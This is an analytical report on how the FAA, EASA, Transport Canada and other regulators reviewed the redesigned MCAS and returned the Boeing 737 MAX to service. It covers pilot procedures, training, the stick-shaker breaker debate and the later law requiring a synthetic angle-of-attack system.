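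No regulator can demonstrate that level of reliability in a simulator, because it would have to watch about 30,000 crews handle the failure without a single loss to be 95% confident. A much smaller test can still expose a badly wrong assumption. If one crew in ten would lose control, a test with 20 crews has an 88% chance of including at least one such crew. Pilot tests are therefore more useful for finding tasks that are too hard than for proving that a task is easy enough. It is safer to change the design so that less depends on a quick reaction.

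### What MCAS had demanded of pilots

The FAA's order returning the MAX to service, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), describes what the original design required of pilots. After a false MCAS command, they had to respond fairly quickly, either by pressing the electric trim switches with long, continuous inputs instead of several short ones or by carrying out the runaway-stabilizer procedure.

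Short trim inputs by the pilots were dangerous because MCAS could start again afterward. If MCAS moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down and the pilots trimmed back only 1.5 degrees before letting go, the stabilizer would end up 1 degree further nose-down than before. After three such cycles, it would be 3 degrees further nose-down.

Pulling back on the control column, a pilot's natural response, did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupts any automatic nose-down trim. The MAX suspends this protection while MCAS is operating, because MCAS has to work when a pilot is pulling back. Boeing had also changed the cutout switches. Earlier models had one switch for the computers' trim commands and another for the pilots' electric trim, so a crew could turn off the first and keep the second. On the MAX, either switch cuts off both.

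That left the manual trim wheel. A public commenter on the FAA's proposal said that moving the stabilizer one degree took 15 turns. At that rate, undoing a 2.5-degree movement would take nearly 40 turns. The wheel also becomes hard to turn when the stabilizer is far out of position and the aircraft is flying too fast, as on the Ethiopian flight.

The FAA concluded that, with the new software, pilots can keep control after any foreseeable failure of the speed trim system by using the column alone. It still tested the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel. It measured the strength of men and women of different sizes, and flew the aircraft much further out of trim than the new MCAS could leave it, at up to the maximum operating speed. It found the forces acceptable and declined requests to restore the older cutout switch arrangement.

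EASA found nothing unreasonable in Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react to the runaways that could still occur, provided that crews had the new procedures and training. It participated fully in all the related tests except those of the "trim re-sync" failure, for which the pandemic made it rely partly on the other authorities. This gap was fairly small because the other authorities' pilots did not work for Boeing either.

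### The flight tests and the joint evaluation

The FAA flew its certification tests from 29 June to 1 July 2020 in a 737-7, the smallest MAX. AIN's *EASA Completes 737 Max Tests* (2020) reported that the Canadian and European flights that followed served partly to validate the data from those tests. Transport Canada began its flights from Boeing Field in Seattle on 26 August, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Schedules Boeing 737 MAX Test Flights For September*, and finished before the end of the month. EASA flew from Vancouver instead because of travel restrictions between Europe and the US. It had scheduled simulator sessions at London Gatwick from the start of September, and it completed its flights by 11 September.

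Transport Canada also used its flights to try additional procedures it considered necessary. David Turnbull told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities that his team had earlier found that nobody had tested the aircraft with the whole speed trim system switched off. The FAA ran that test at Canada's urging, and the aircraft was quite controllable.

Test pilots are a poor guide to how ordinary crews will cope with failures, because handling failures is a test pilot's job. The four authorities therefore also convened a Joint Operational Evaluation Board, which met at Gatwick from 14 September to examine Boeing's proposed checklists and training. Airline pilots from the US, Canada, Brazil and the EU took part, with widely varying experience. At least one had few flying hours and only a commercial licence. Unlike a crew on a routine flight, though,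 these pilots presumably knew that something was about to go wrong.

The board found that three parts of the unreliable airspeed checklist might need refinement. After the evaluation and a public consultation, the FAA simplified the checklist and corrected several mistakes. One mistake was an "or" that should have been "and" in the instruction for when the captain's and first officer's altitude readings were both unreliable.

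### Too much to do at once

On a 737, a failed angle-of-attack sensor eventually leads the crew to the unreliable-airspeed procedure, because the sensor's data also affect the airspeed and altitude displays. Stumo (2020), whose daughter died on a flight in Ethiopia, quoted Captain Chesley "Sully" Sullenberger in *Statement of Michael Stumo*, his testimony to US senators. Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, said the failed sensor on the Ethiopian flight had set off loud false warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and, at the same time, too fast.

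In EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2020), the revised procedure begins roughly as follows:

1. Disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switch off the flight directors, which display steering guidance.
2. Set a known nose angle and engine power: 10 degrees and 80% with the flaps extended, or 4 degrees and 75% with them retracted.
3. Look for an airspeed display that can be trusted. If none is obvious, compare the readings with a table of expected speeds and reject any that differs by more than 20 knots.
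4. Look for a reliable altitude reading.

The crew do the first two steps from memory. These steps should keep the aircraft flying safely while they work through the rest.

EASA's simulator sessions had confirmed that the original procedure gave crews an excessive workload. EASA judged that the revised procedure, which includes an option to silence a false stick shaker, made the workload manageable.

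Several groups, including the British pilots' union and Ethiopian Airlines, asked the FAA for a combined checklist for failures that cause both unreliable airspeed and a runaway stabilizer. The FAA refused because a checklist has to work for every possible cause. After several crews had tried the relevant failures, it also concluded that the order of the two separate checklists was no longer critical with the new MCAS. This is a reasonable answer, though it again depends on the software stopping the runaway.

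EASA's pilots checked Boeing's process for working out the consequences of single and multiple failures, including failures that set off others, and found that some results in Boeing's simulator did not match its documents. EASA also found that the process gave far too little attention to human factors. It identified no unsafe condition, so it allowed the aircraft to return to service and agreed with Boeing on improvements for a later model. EASA did not report how many results differed or by how much, so it is hard to tell whether Boeing's predictions were badly wrong or slightly off. Still, the comparison was a useful check, and it needed only Boeing's documents and simulator and a few pilots from outside the company.

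EASA assumed that pilots would take one second to recognise an autopilot malfunction, whereas Boeing had assumed half a second. On that basis, EASA proposed minimum heights for using the autopilot on approaches with only one autopilot channel engaged. These were 111 feet above the ground for the 737-8 and 130 feet for the 737-9. The FAA's directive contained no corresponding limit. In demonstrations of an autopilot malfunction on approach, the aircraft lost 8 feet when the pilot recovered without delay, but 31 or 35 feet, depending on the model, when the pilot waited up to a second after recognising the problem.

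### Whether to let pilots silence the stick shaker

Even with the new software, a false sensor reading can set off the stick shaker. Pilots could stop the shaking only by pulling a circuit breaker to cut the device's power.

Transport Canada wanted the flight manual to explain how to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. Turnbull said the regulator's own evaluation had found the false warning considerably distracting. EASA's reason was that silencing a false stall warning on one side makes it easier to recognise a real one on the other. Pulling the breaker also removes the extra force that the aircraft adds to the control column when it wrongly detects a stall.

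The FAA considered the procedure and rejected it in November 2020. It had tested false stick-shaker warnings at critical moments, such as take-off, and found that crews could cope now that MCAS would not keep trimming against them. It had four main objections to using the breakers:

- A false warning is distracting but does not make the aircraft harder to control.
- Some pilots cannot conveniently reach the breakers from their seats.
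- The extra steps would lengthen a checklist that is already demanding.
- A pilot who pulls the wrong breaker could create another hazard.

Some FAA staff also objected on principle. In AviationPros' *Foreign Regulators Demand Substantial New Changes to Boeing 737 Max Flight Controls*, an unnamed FAA safety engineer said breakers are for maintenance, not for operating the aircraft.

The crash of an Indonesia AirAsia flight in 2014 was a worrying precedent. Investigators found that the captain had apparently pulled a breaker linked to a malfunctioning computer before the Airbus crashed, according to Arab News' *Debate over pulling fuses widens regulatory cracks on 737 MAX* (2020). But that breaker controlled a different system, and investigators disagreed about how far the captain had departed from the manual. The case is a stronger argument against improvising than against a written procedure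 that crews have practised. Nicholas Robinson of Transport Canada similarly said that some pilots do pull breakers and that an established procedure is better than reacting on the spot.

However, few pilots seem to pull a circuit breaker unprompted. In a Boeing study of 27 stick-shaker incidents on 737s since 2001, only one crew had done so. Canada's procedure would therefore probably make the practice more common, as well as safer for the few who would have done it anyway.

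Transport Canada and EASA adopted the procedure as an option and required coloured caps on the breakers. Under EASA's version, pilots deactivate only the shaker giving the false warning, so the one on the other side still works. Tim Perry, who led the Canadian branch of the Air Line Pilots Association, normally considered pulling breakers outdated, but supported this use after what he called a thorough evaluation.

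The caps only partly address the FAA's concern that crews might pull the wrong breaker. They distinguish the stick-shaker breakers from their neighbours, but the crew still have to choose the correct side. However, a crew that is too busy can leave the breaker alone, and a crew that has the aircraft under control may benefit from the quiet. This makes the Canadian and European version slightly preferable, at least for crews who have practised it. Transport Canada did not suggest that an aircraft without the procedure was inherently unsafe.

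A control within easy reach would be better than either version. Boeing was discussing adding one in 2020, and a later US law required a way to silence these alerts. Primeau, the flight controls engineer, complained that foreign authorities could get immediate changes only to procedures, such as how to identify and pull the breakers, while design changes had to wait. That is largely true of the cockpit warnings, but foreign authorities had also pressed for a repair to the stabilizer wiring, and Boeing had to make that physical change before the aircraft returned.

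### The proposal to remove MCAS

On 19 November 2019, a year before the FAA cleared the MAX, Jim Marko of Transport Canada emailed colleagues at the FAA, EASA and ANAC that "MCAS has to go". Marko managed aircraft integration and safety assessment. The trade publication The Air Current published his email and the accompanying slides.

Marko was troubled that new problems kept appearing in the revised software. With so many unresolved, he feared that regulators would accept it for nontechnical reasons. He also doubted that they could foresee everything that might go wrong with MCAS. One open problem concerned the limit on stabilizer movement, which was supposed to ensure that pilots could always overcome MCAS with the control column. Marko called the limit "ineffective". He proposed removing MCAS and accepting that the MAX would handle slightly differently from its predecessor in some conditions.

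The public replies barely addressed Marko's argument. Transport Canada said the email reflected working-level discussions and views it had not systematically reviewed. The FAA called the email an example of robust exchanges between authorities, and Boeing said it would keep giving regulators the information they requested. The Air Current cited a New York Times report that Linh Le, an FAA safety engineer who received the email, shared Marko's assessment.

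The FAA gave a fuller answer a year later, when it responded to members of the public who also wanted MCAS removed. It pointed out that the rules allow a manufacturer to use a system like MCAS to produce the required control forces. The FAA had also confirmed in tests that, after a false activation, pilots could control the aircraft using only the column, which addressed the problem Marko had raised about the limit.

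This showed that the redesigned MCAS met the rules. Marko acknowledged that removing MCAS would affect compliance, but he was mainly weighing a known and fairly mild handling problem against unknown faults in a complicated system. The finding that the MAX is controllable without MCAS helped to justify the redesign, but it also makes removal look less risky.

The main argument against removing MCAS is that regulators would have had to relax a stall rule, and pilots would have lost some of the column force that warns them they are pulling too hard. A replacement system would have had its own unknown faults. Marko's case for removal was strong in November 2019, when the software still had many open problems, but weaker by December 2020, when Transport Canada approved the design with MCAS still in it.

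### From a computer course to a simulator

Before the crashes, pilots who already flew the previous 737 generation could qualify on the MAX with a computer course and no simulator session. According to AviationPros, an engineer's ethics complaint and emails by Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX documented that the company had rejected Synthetic Airspeed so that pilots would not need simulator training. That system, used on the Boeing 787, cross-checks the angle-of-attack sensors against other data.

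Brazil required training on MCAS after its 2017 evaluation, but Robinson said that Canada was the first to argue for simulator training during the MAX's return to service. Turnbull's team then found that existing training simulators could not run the runaway-stabilizer procedure properly. So even if regulators had insisted on simulator sessions in 2017, crews might not have been able to practise the response that the safety of MCAS depended on.

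The joint board concluded that all airline pilots flying the MAX needed special training on the ground and in a full flight simulator. EASA required pilots to complete it before flying the aircraft again, and specified five areas for practical training:

- stabilizer trim
- a runaway stabilizer
- the flight control computers and MCAS
- unreliable airspeed
- several cockpit alerts at once.

EASA let pilots do some of the exercises in a simulator of the previous 737 generation, because the board had found it equivalent for those manoeuvres. It also told airlines to make sure that turning the manual trim wheel in each simulator took a realistic amount of force. If it did not, the operator had to stop using that simulator for manual trim exercises.

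The FAA and Transport Canada also required their airlines to give pilots simulator training. Some commenters on the FAA's proposal wanted a separate pilot qualification for the MAX. The FAA kept a single qualification for all 737s, but applied the new areas of emphasis to the previous generation too, so that pilots who fly both would have consistent training.

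## Deciding whether to accept, add to or delay the American terms for return

On 18 November 2020 the FAA issued a directive setting its terms for the MAX's return and notified other countries' authorities the same day. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its airline had to install the new flight-control and display software, reroute the stabilizer wiring, revise the flight manual, test the angle-of-attack sensors and make a trial flight. According to FAA (2020), the directive covered US-registered aircraft, so each country that had banned the MAX had to decide for itself when and how to lift its ban.

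A regulator could adopt the FAA's terms, adopt them with additions, or keep its ban in place. *Operations of Boeing 737-8/9 MAX* (2021), a directive from Malaysia's regulator, CAAM, states that 176 states had lifted their bans by September 2021 and that many were adopting or adapting the FAA's directive. The table compares nine decisions.

| Authority | Date | Instrument | Difference from the FAA's terms | Stated reason |
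|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (FAA) | 18 Nov 2020 | Airworthiness directive | Not applicable | The changes correct the unsafe condition |
| Brazil (ANAC) | 25 Nov 2020 | Adoption of the FAA's directive | None | Agreed with the FAA after its own review |
| Canada | 18 Jan 2021 | Own directive, and an order on training | Option to silence a false stick shaker, with coloured caps on the breakers; some training | Lower workload for pilots |
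| EU (EASA) | 27 Jan 2021 | Own directive, and another for foreign airlines | Stick-shaker option and caps; no RNP AR approaches; a higher minimum height for the autopilot | Its own tests and review |
| United Kingdom | 27 Jan 2021 | Own directive, and another for all operators | Caps and approach ban, as in Europe | EASA's technical findings |
| United Arab Emirates | 17 Feb 2021 | Safety decision | Airlines must plan for the differences between the FAA and EASA | A technical committee's evaluation |
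| Australia | 26 Feb 2021 | Repeal of its ban | None | Accepted the terms of the home regulator |
| Singapore | 6 Sept 2021 | Own directive, requiring compliance with the FAA's | More simulator training | Its own assessment, and nine months of flights elsewhere |
| China | 2 Dec 2021 | Own directive | Stick-shaker option and caps | The changes are adequate |

### Adopting the FAA's terms

Brazil's regulator, ANAC, was the first to follow the FAA, a week later. It had been working on the redesign since April 2019 and agreed with the FAA on all the necessary technical and regulatory points. It revoked its grounding order and added nothing to the FAA's terms, because the FAA's directive applies automatically in Brazil. The decision therefore looks the same as one from a country that had checked nothing, although ANAC had done its own review. On 9 December Gol became the first airline to return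 the MAX to service.

Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) ended its ban on 26 February 2021 with the *Temporary Prohibition of Operations (Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft) Direction Repeal Instrument 2021* (2021). CASA accepted the FAA's requirements because the FAA was the home regulator, and CASA's engineers saw no need for more, according to ch-aviation's *Australia ungrounds the B737 MAX* (2021). No Australian airline flew the MAX at the time, so a long review would have protected few people beyond the passengers of visiting airlines.

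### Adding to them

Canada announced on the day of the FAA's decision that its own terms would differ. In Transport Canada's *Statement by Minister Garneau on Federal Aviation Administration’s certification of changes* (2020), the transport minister said the differences would include additional procedures on the flight deck and before flight, and different training. Transport Canada approved the design changes in December and issued its directive on 18 January. A separate order made the new training compulsory, and the ban on commercial flights ended on 20 January.

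EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2021-0039* (2021) followed on 27 January. EASA formally declined to adopt the FAA's directive, but both agencies required the new software, the wiring change, the sensor test and the trial flight.

The UK CAA's *Airworthiness Directive G-2021-0001* (2021) shows how each of its 15 numbered paragraphs compares with the FAA's directive. Four correspond, four correspond but with differences, and seven have no counterpart. This count exaggerates the disagreement, because most of the seven deal with pilot training and simulators, which the FAA handled outside its directive, and EASA judged the FAA's training programme equivalent to its own.

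The Emirati regulator adopted the same requirements as the FAA, but told its airlines to prepare for the ways in which EASA's differed, particularly on the stick shaker (ch-aviation, 2021). The regulator's head said a technical committee had evaluated the requirements of EASA, Boeing and the FAA (Sharjah 24, *GCAA*, 2021). This was a practical compromise for a country whose airlines fly to places that follow either set of rules.

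Singapore's regulator took longer. It assessed the design changes, then reviewed nine months of flights in countries where the aircraft had already returned and found no notable safety issues (CAAS, 2021). It required the FAA's changes and added simulator training on managing workload in an emergency.

Waiting for other countries' experience with an aircraft takes little effort, but a regulator needs a great many flights to learn much from the absence of crashes. Before the grounding, the MAX had crashed twice in roughly 400,000 flights, or five times per million. If the returned aircraft had made 200,000 flights by September 2021, a fleet as dangerous as the old one would still have had a 37% chance of completing them without a crash. That chance would fall to 5% after about 600,000 flights. Singapore's review was more useful than this suggests if the data included minor events, such as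 sensor failures that crews had handled safely.

### Regulators that relied on EASA

Some countries, most clearly Albania, in effect switched from relying on the FAA to relying on EASA. The Albanian Civil Aviation Authority's *Airworthiness Directive 2021/01* (2021) adopts EASA's directive in full and records that Albania did not adopt the FAA's. Much of the wording is EASA's, including a sentence that calls the document an EASA directive. EASA must still approve the conditions for certain ferry flights.

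Britain took a larger part in the work. It had left the EU's aviation system at the end of 2020, and according to a Reuters report in The Peninsula, the MAX was its regulator's first significant safety decision since then. The UK CAA used EASA as its "technical agent", reviewed EASA's work, and took part in pilot-training forums and simulator evaluations. It did not claim to have repeated the technical investigation. It had held full responsibility for less than a month and had six MAX aircraft on its register, all flown by TUI, so it would have struggled to do so.

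The director of New Zealand's aviation regulator met his counterparts from Australia and Singapore, and they agreed that the American, Canadian and European directives together gave assurance that the MAX could operate safely, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2021). New Zealand had no MAX on its register and chose to clear foreign operators case by case.

Relying on EASA gave these countries a more independent check than the FAA's approval alone, because EASA had flown its own tests and was not the authority that had originally certified the aircraft. But they still depended on Boeing's data, which was also used for all three directives that New Zealand named.

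### How much the additions mattered

Transport Canada said its additions did not imply that an aircraft meeting only the FAA's terms was "inherently unsafe". In its view, the additions gave pilots a way to reduce their workload in specific conditions and put more emphasis on certain parts of the training.

Transport Canada's actions suggest that it did not think the coloured caps made the difference between a safe aircraft and a dangerous one. When Canada lifted its ban, it let foreign airlines bring in their MAX aircraft too. An American airline could therefore fly to Toronto in an aircraft without the caps on the same day that a Canadian airline could not take off without them.

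The statement was also convenient for Canada, because Article 33 of the Chicago Convention generally requires it to recognise American certificates of airworthiness for visiting aircraft. If Canada had called the American version unsafe, it would have needed grounds for keeping US airlines' aircraft out, and would have had to explain why its closest aviation partner was wrong.

EASA's rules for foreign airlines show which of its additions it considered essential. EASA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021) let a foreign airline fly to the EU after meeting either the FAA's directive or EASA's, so the airline did not need EASA's coloured caps or stick-shaker procedure. But it could not fly RNP AR approaches, because a single failed angle-of-attack sensor could remove the guidance that pilots need on them. The UK CAA's *Boeing 737-8, Boeing 737-8200 and Boeing 737-9 (MAX) Return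 to Service Requirements* (2021) made the same distinction for foreign aircraft in British airspace.

So EASA treated the approach ban as a safety limit for everyone and the stick-shaker option as an improvement for its own operators. European and American MAXs differed very little physically. Under EASA's directive, a new aircraft built with the corrected software and wiring needed only caps on its stick-shaker circuit breakers to end its suspension, although its pilots still had to be trained.

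### Costly duplication or an influence on the design

The foreign reviews took a great deal of work and ended close to the FAA's design. They may have mostly duplicated what the FAA had done, or their demands may have already changed the design by the time the FAA published it.

There is good evidence that the separate reviews duplicated work. The European, British and Chinese directives specify the same version of the flight-control software and the same Boeing instructions for installing it. Aviation Today called EASA's directive "nearly a replica" of the FAA's, except on the stick shaker and precision approaches. Australia reached much the same result as Canada without Canada's 15,000 hours of review. EASA's approval also came ten weeks after the FAA's, and European airlines could not use their MAXs in the meantime.

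However, comparing the final directives is a poor way to measure foreign regulators' influence. Any foreign demand that the FAA accepted before publishing its draft on 6 August 2020 would appear in that draft as an American requirement. The differences between the final directives are mostly demands that the FAA refused, such as the stick-shaker procedure.

The timing of some demands supports the second reading. EASA sent Boeing its flight and simulator requirements in May 2019, more than a year before the draft. By March 2020, foreign regulators were pressing for a repair to the stabilizer wiring, which the FAA later required. Canada was the first to argue for simulator training, which the FAA also later required. The FAA also tested the aircraft with the whole speed trim system switched off because Canada urged it to. Transport Canada said it had helped shape many of the FAA's decisions,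 and these examples make that claim credible, although it had an obvious interest in making it.

It is unclear whether the FAA would have decided differently without foreign pressure. That pressure may only have made the wiring repair happen sooner, and Boeing had begun to redesign MCAS before any of the foreign reviews started.

The foreign authorities also influenced changes that came too late to appear in the directives. AVweb's *Canada, Europe Add MAX Fixes* reported that the FAA had approved flight-control changes wanted by Canada and the EU, which Boeing was to make after the aircraft returned to service. They included a way to shut off a false stick shaker warning and redundancy equivalent to a third angle-of-attack sensor.

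The Canadian and European reviews seem to have improved the terms in minor ways and sped up at least one repair, without changing the core of the redesign. ANAC's review looks more like duplication, since it ended with no additions and there is little sign that Brazil made a separate demand. But ANAC could not have known in advance that it would add nothing, and its earlier evaluation had singled out MCAS when the FAA's had not.

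A review that changes nothing can still be worth its cost if it had a reasonable chance of finding a serious fault. EASA's 33 person-years would cost less than $7 million at the rate assumed earlier. The two crashes killed an average of 173 people each. Assuming a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, preventing one such crash is worth about $1.7 billion. The review would be worth its cost if it had at least a 1 in 250 chance of preventing a crash that the other authorities would not have prevented.

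That seems a low bar for the first outside review of an aircraft whose original certification had gone so badly wrong, but a higher one for the fourth review of the same data. The calculation also leaves out the costs to Boeing and to airlines with idle aircraft, although the delay cost them less than it would have in 2019 because the pandemic had reduced demand for flights.

### The objections of January 2021

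EASA published its proposed terms on 24 November 2020 and received 38 comments. The European Parliament's transport committee questioned EASA's executive director, Patrick Ky, on 25 January 2021, two days before the final approval.

According to Aviation Today, members asked how independent EASA had been of the FAA, and whether the position of the engines made the aircraft unstable. Ky replied that his agency had "started from scratch". It had re-examined the original safety assessment of the flight controls, the hazard analysis and the assumptions about how fast crews would react. EASA's flight tests without MCAS had already addressed stability. Ky said that none of the 38 comments had justified a major change to the draft.

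Ky also had to explain why an Air Canada MAX flying without passengers had made an emergency landing in December. He said the cause was an engine problem unrelated to MCAS or the flight controls, and that EASA had followed the incident closely.

When EASA approved the aircraft's return, Ky went further and said that the agency had worked "in full independence" of Boeing and the FAA and without economic or political pressure, as quoted in Mining Weekly's *Boeing 737 MAX cleared to return to service by European aviation regulators*. Outsiders cannot check a claim about pressure, so EASA's refusal to follow the FAA on the stick shaker and the precision approaches is better evidence of its independence than his statement. Still, a hearing two days before the decision gave members of the Parliament little chance to change the outcome.

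Two earlier critics had raised more technical objections. Michael Stumo, a victim's father, told US senators that one failed sensor could set off contradictory warnings, and the engineer Gilles Primeau complained that design changes had to wait.

EASA let the 737 MAX return without an extra angle-of-attack sensor, but Boeing had agreed to develop an improvement to the sensor system for the 737-10, a later model, and then fit it to existing aircraft. Hospitality Ireland reported that EASA had "dropped calls" for the extra sensor, though it would be fairer to say that EASA had put off the problem. In its report on the return to service, EASA said that the new software, procedures and training already made the aircraft safe, and that later changes would make it safer. Its tests of the new software were consistent with this. But passengers would fly for some time on an aircraft whose warning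 system EASA wanted to improve.

### China's return to service

China was the first country to ground the MAX and among the last to let it fly again. Its regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), had set three conditions, according to The Herald's *CAAC issues airworthiness directive on Boeing 737 MAX*: certified design changes, proper pilot training, and definite findings from the crash investigations.

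These were reasonable conditions, and the second and third resembled EASA's. But for a long time there was little visible progress. AirInsight reported that China first signalled in July 2021 that it was willing to discuss the MAX again. Boeing then sent a 737-7 prototype to Shanghai, where it made one demonstration flight off the coast. Boeing's chief executive said flight testing for China's approval had finished in the third quarter, according to Aviation Today's *China Issues Airworthiness Directive for Boeing 737 MAX System and Manual Changes* (2021).

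CAAC issued its directive on 2 December 2021. *Corrective actions of Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) unsafe condition* (CAAC, 2021) attributes both crashes to a single false sensor reading that repeatedly activated MCAS, and finds Boeing's corrections adequate. It requires the coloured caps and lets pilots silence a false stick shaker, for the same reason as EASA, but does not ban RNP AR approaches. China thus asked for slightly more than the FAA and less than EASA.

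The directive contains no notable requirement that other countries had not imposed, so an unresolved technical objection probably did not cause the delay. Safety could still explain part of the wait, because a regulator may need time to satisfy itself about a design it ends up accepting unchanged. Singapore waited until September 2021 for this kind of reason. Pandemic travel restrictions also complicated the European and Canadian flight tests, and may have done the same in China.

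The delay that followed is harder to explain on safety grounds. China Daily's *China aviation authority issues airworthiness directive on Boeing 737 MAX* (2021) noted that the directive gave no date for lifting the ban. The next day, the CAAC said it expected commercial flights by the end of 2021 or early 2022, according to The Star's *Boeing 737 Max is approved for service in China* (2021). Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, some 13 months after the CAAC had found the corrections adequate.

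Outside China, airlines took weeks to modify stored aircraft and train pilots. Gol was flying two weeks after ANAC's approval, and Canadian airlines were ready about a month after Transport Canada approved their training. China's fleet was much larger, at 96 aircraft, but its airlines did not have to prepare every aircraft before flying the first.

Trade is a plausible explanation for China's delay. Lee's *Boeing 737 MAX to return to China's skies* describes the MAX as a key part of the "phase-one" trade deal between the US and China, and Boeing sold a quarter of its annual output to Chinese buyers before the grounding. Holding back approval would have given Beijing some leverage over Washington. But this shows only that China had a motive, and the ban also hurt Chinese airlines, which had paid for aircraft they could not use. Weak demand may also have contributed to the delay, because pandemic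 lockdowns sharply reduced domestic flying in China during 2022 and its airlines had less need of the MAX.

Safety concerns are therefore a good explanation for China's decision to ground the aircraft, and a reasonable one for some of the wait before December 2021. Weak demand and trade politics are both more likely explanations for the further delay than doubts about the design, but there is too little public evidence to say which of the two mattered more.

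## After approval: enforcing promises and deciding how far to rely on the FAA again

When EASA let the MAX fly again in January 2021, it left eight pieces of work for later. It did not think any of them justified keeping the aircraft on the ground, but it gave up some leverage over Boeing by ending the grounding. The most important item was a further check on angle-of-attack data, which Boeing agreed to develop for the 737-10, the longest MAX, and then fit to the rest of the fleet. Almost six years later, the 737-10 has an American certificate but has not yet carried passengers.

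### A third opinion on the angle of attack

The 2020 software can detect that the two sensors disagree, but not which one is wrong. A third source would help identify the faulty sensor. If the two sensors read 4 and 21 degrees and the third source gives 5, the reading of 21 is probably false.

EASA asked Boeing to consider a third physical angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing studied the idea but rejected it, FlightGlobal reported in 2021. EASA accepted that adding the sensor would have been a major engineering job because of the 737's old arrangement of independent computers, and that no rule required it. Boeing instead proposed better monitoring of the existing sensors and a switch that lets pilots choose a reliable source of air data. EASA considered this sound and more robust than the current system, though a sensor failure might still disable some functions of the speed trim system.

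Boeing has since described the update as a third, "synthetic" sensor, according to FlightGlobal, meaning a calculation that estimates the angle from other measurements. Boeing had rejected a related system, Synthetic Airspeed, for the original MAX.

Faulty input data could make an estimate wrong. But an estimate may protect better than a third vane against mistakes that affect every vane, such as faulty calibration.

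Boeing proposed to develop the change within two years, by about early 2023. It began testing the new data source in March 2022. At the Farnborough Airshow that July, it showed a second improvement, switches that silence false stall and overspeed warnings and replace the awkward procedure of pulling a circuit breaker.

### How the promise became American law

EASA could enforce the promise on the 737-10 by refusing to validate the aircraft without the new system. It had less power over the 737-8s and 737-9s already in service, because it had just declared them safe. Unless EASA found a new unsafe condition, the retrofit depended largely on Boeing keeping its promise.

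The US Congress provided a firmer basis, mainly because Boeing needed relief from a deadline. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, barred the FAA from certifying airliners without an advanced crew alerting system after two years. The 737-7 and 737-10 still had the old system, and neither would be certified in time. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* explains that few people had expected the deadline to matter, but the FAA was examining Boeing's work more closely and certification was taking longer.

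Senator Maria Cantwell proposed exempting the two models on condition that the MAX fleet received the improvements Boeing had promised EASA. Other members of Congress wanted an unconditional exemption. Aviacionline noted that if they had won, European airlines would probably have had to meet higher standards than American ones.

Congress set the conditions in section 501 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which it passed in late December 2022. The alerting requirement now covers only aircraft whose manufacturers applied for a certificate on or after 27 December 2020, so the 737-7 and 737-10 are exempt. In return, every MAX must receive the two upgrades.

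EASA deserves much of the credit for the content of this law, since Boeing had agreed to develop both upgrades to satisfy the agency. EASA also helped by publishing what Boeing had agreed to do. The FAA had acknowledged that more work would follow but had not published a list, according to Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return*. Still, a foreign regulator cannot count on a manufacturer needing an exemption at a time that helps the regulator enforce an agreement.

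### The duties and their deadlines

The exact duties are in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), a notice of 15 December 2025. The required enhancements are a synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means to shut off stall warnings and overspeed alerts, or their equivalents. The deadlines run from the date of the 737-10's type certificate, which the FAA issued on 20 October 2026:

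- From 20 October 2027, the FAA may not issue an original airworthiness certificate for any MAX unless its type design includes the enhancements.
- From 20 October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX unless its type design includes the enhancements and the individual aircraft conforms to that design.

The first duty applies to each newly built aircraft, including models that Boeing has produced for years. Aviation Week had described it more narrowly, as a rule for new variants. The second duty covers aircraft already in service.

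The FAA plans to certify the enhancements on the 737-10 and then on the other models. It will monitor Boeing and the airlines to make sure that the installation instructions arrive in time and that the airlines do the work. The FAA's notice to operators, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, said that Boeing has to pay and that airlines should expect the hardware installation instructions only after the 737-10 was certified.

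Both notices are about enforcement in the United States. The FAA intends to check the retrofit of US-registered aircraft, so a MAX that stays in Europe or Asia may need an order from its own regulator. New aircraft are less of a concern, because Boeing promises in *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) to install the new system during production on all MAX models. Aviation Week considered wider adoption of the retrofit certain. That is probably right for Europe, given what Boeing agreed with EASA, but a regulator elsewhere would be wise to set its own date. It might also ask Boeing to confirm who pays, because the law covers the cost of enhancements that American law requires.

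The biggest weakness of section 501 is that its deadlines depend on when the 737-10 is certified. The FAA did not certify that model until October 2026, partly because of an unrelated problem with the engine anti-ice system. Each month of delay gave airlines another month to fly older aircraft without the upgrade. The certification of the 737-7 in August 2026 did not affect the deadlines. The final deadline falls nine days before the eleventh anniversary of the Lion Air crash.

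Congress had some reason not to set a fixed date. Airlines cannot install a system before the FAA approves it, so a missed deadline could have grounded the fleet over an improvement that EASA did not consider essential to safety. But Congress could have set a date and let the FAA extend it with a public explanation. Boeing would then have had a reason to finish the sensor work even if the 737-10 was late for other reasons.

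### EASA's other follow-up items

EASA tied four of its eight items to the validation of the 737-10 and gave two others their own deadlines.

| Item | When EASA expected it |
|---|---|
| Further check on angle-of-attack data | 737-10 validation |
| Updates to less critical safety analyses, with extra technical checks | 737-10 validation |
| A better process for safety analysis | 737-10 validation |
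| A better process for development assurance | 737-10 validation |
| Study of how crews use the alerting system | Within 12 months of the return to service |
| Review of which further emergency procedures belong in the flight manual | Within 6 months of the return to service |
| Proof of protection against lightning and strong radio signals | Through the ordinary process for aircraft in service |
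| Documents supporting the new maintenance checks | No fixed date |

Tying work to the next model gave EASA a strong means of enforcement. Boeing has 1,555 orders for the 737-10, more than 30% of its outstanding MAX orders (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*), and it cannot deliver the model to any EU airline until EASA is satisfied. As with the American law, the drawback is that any delay to the model also delays the work tied to it.

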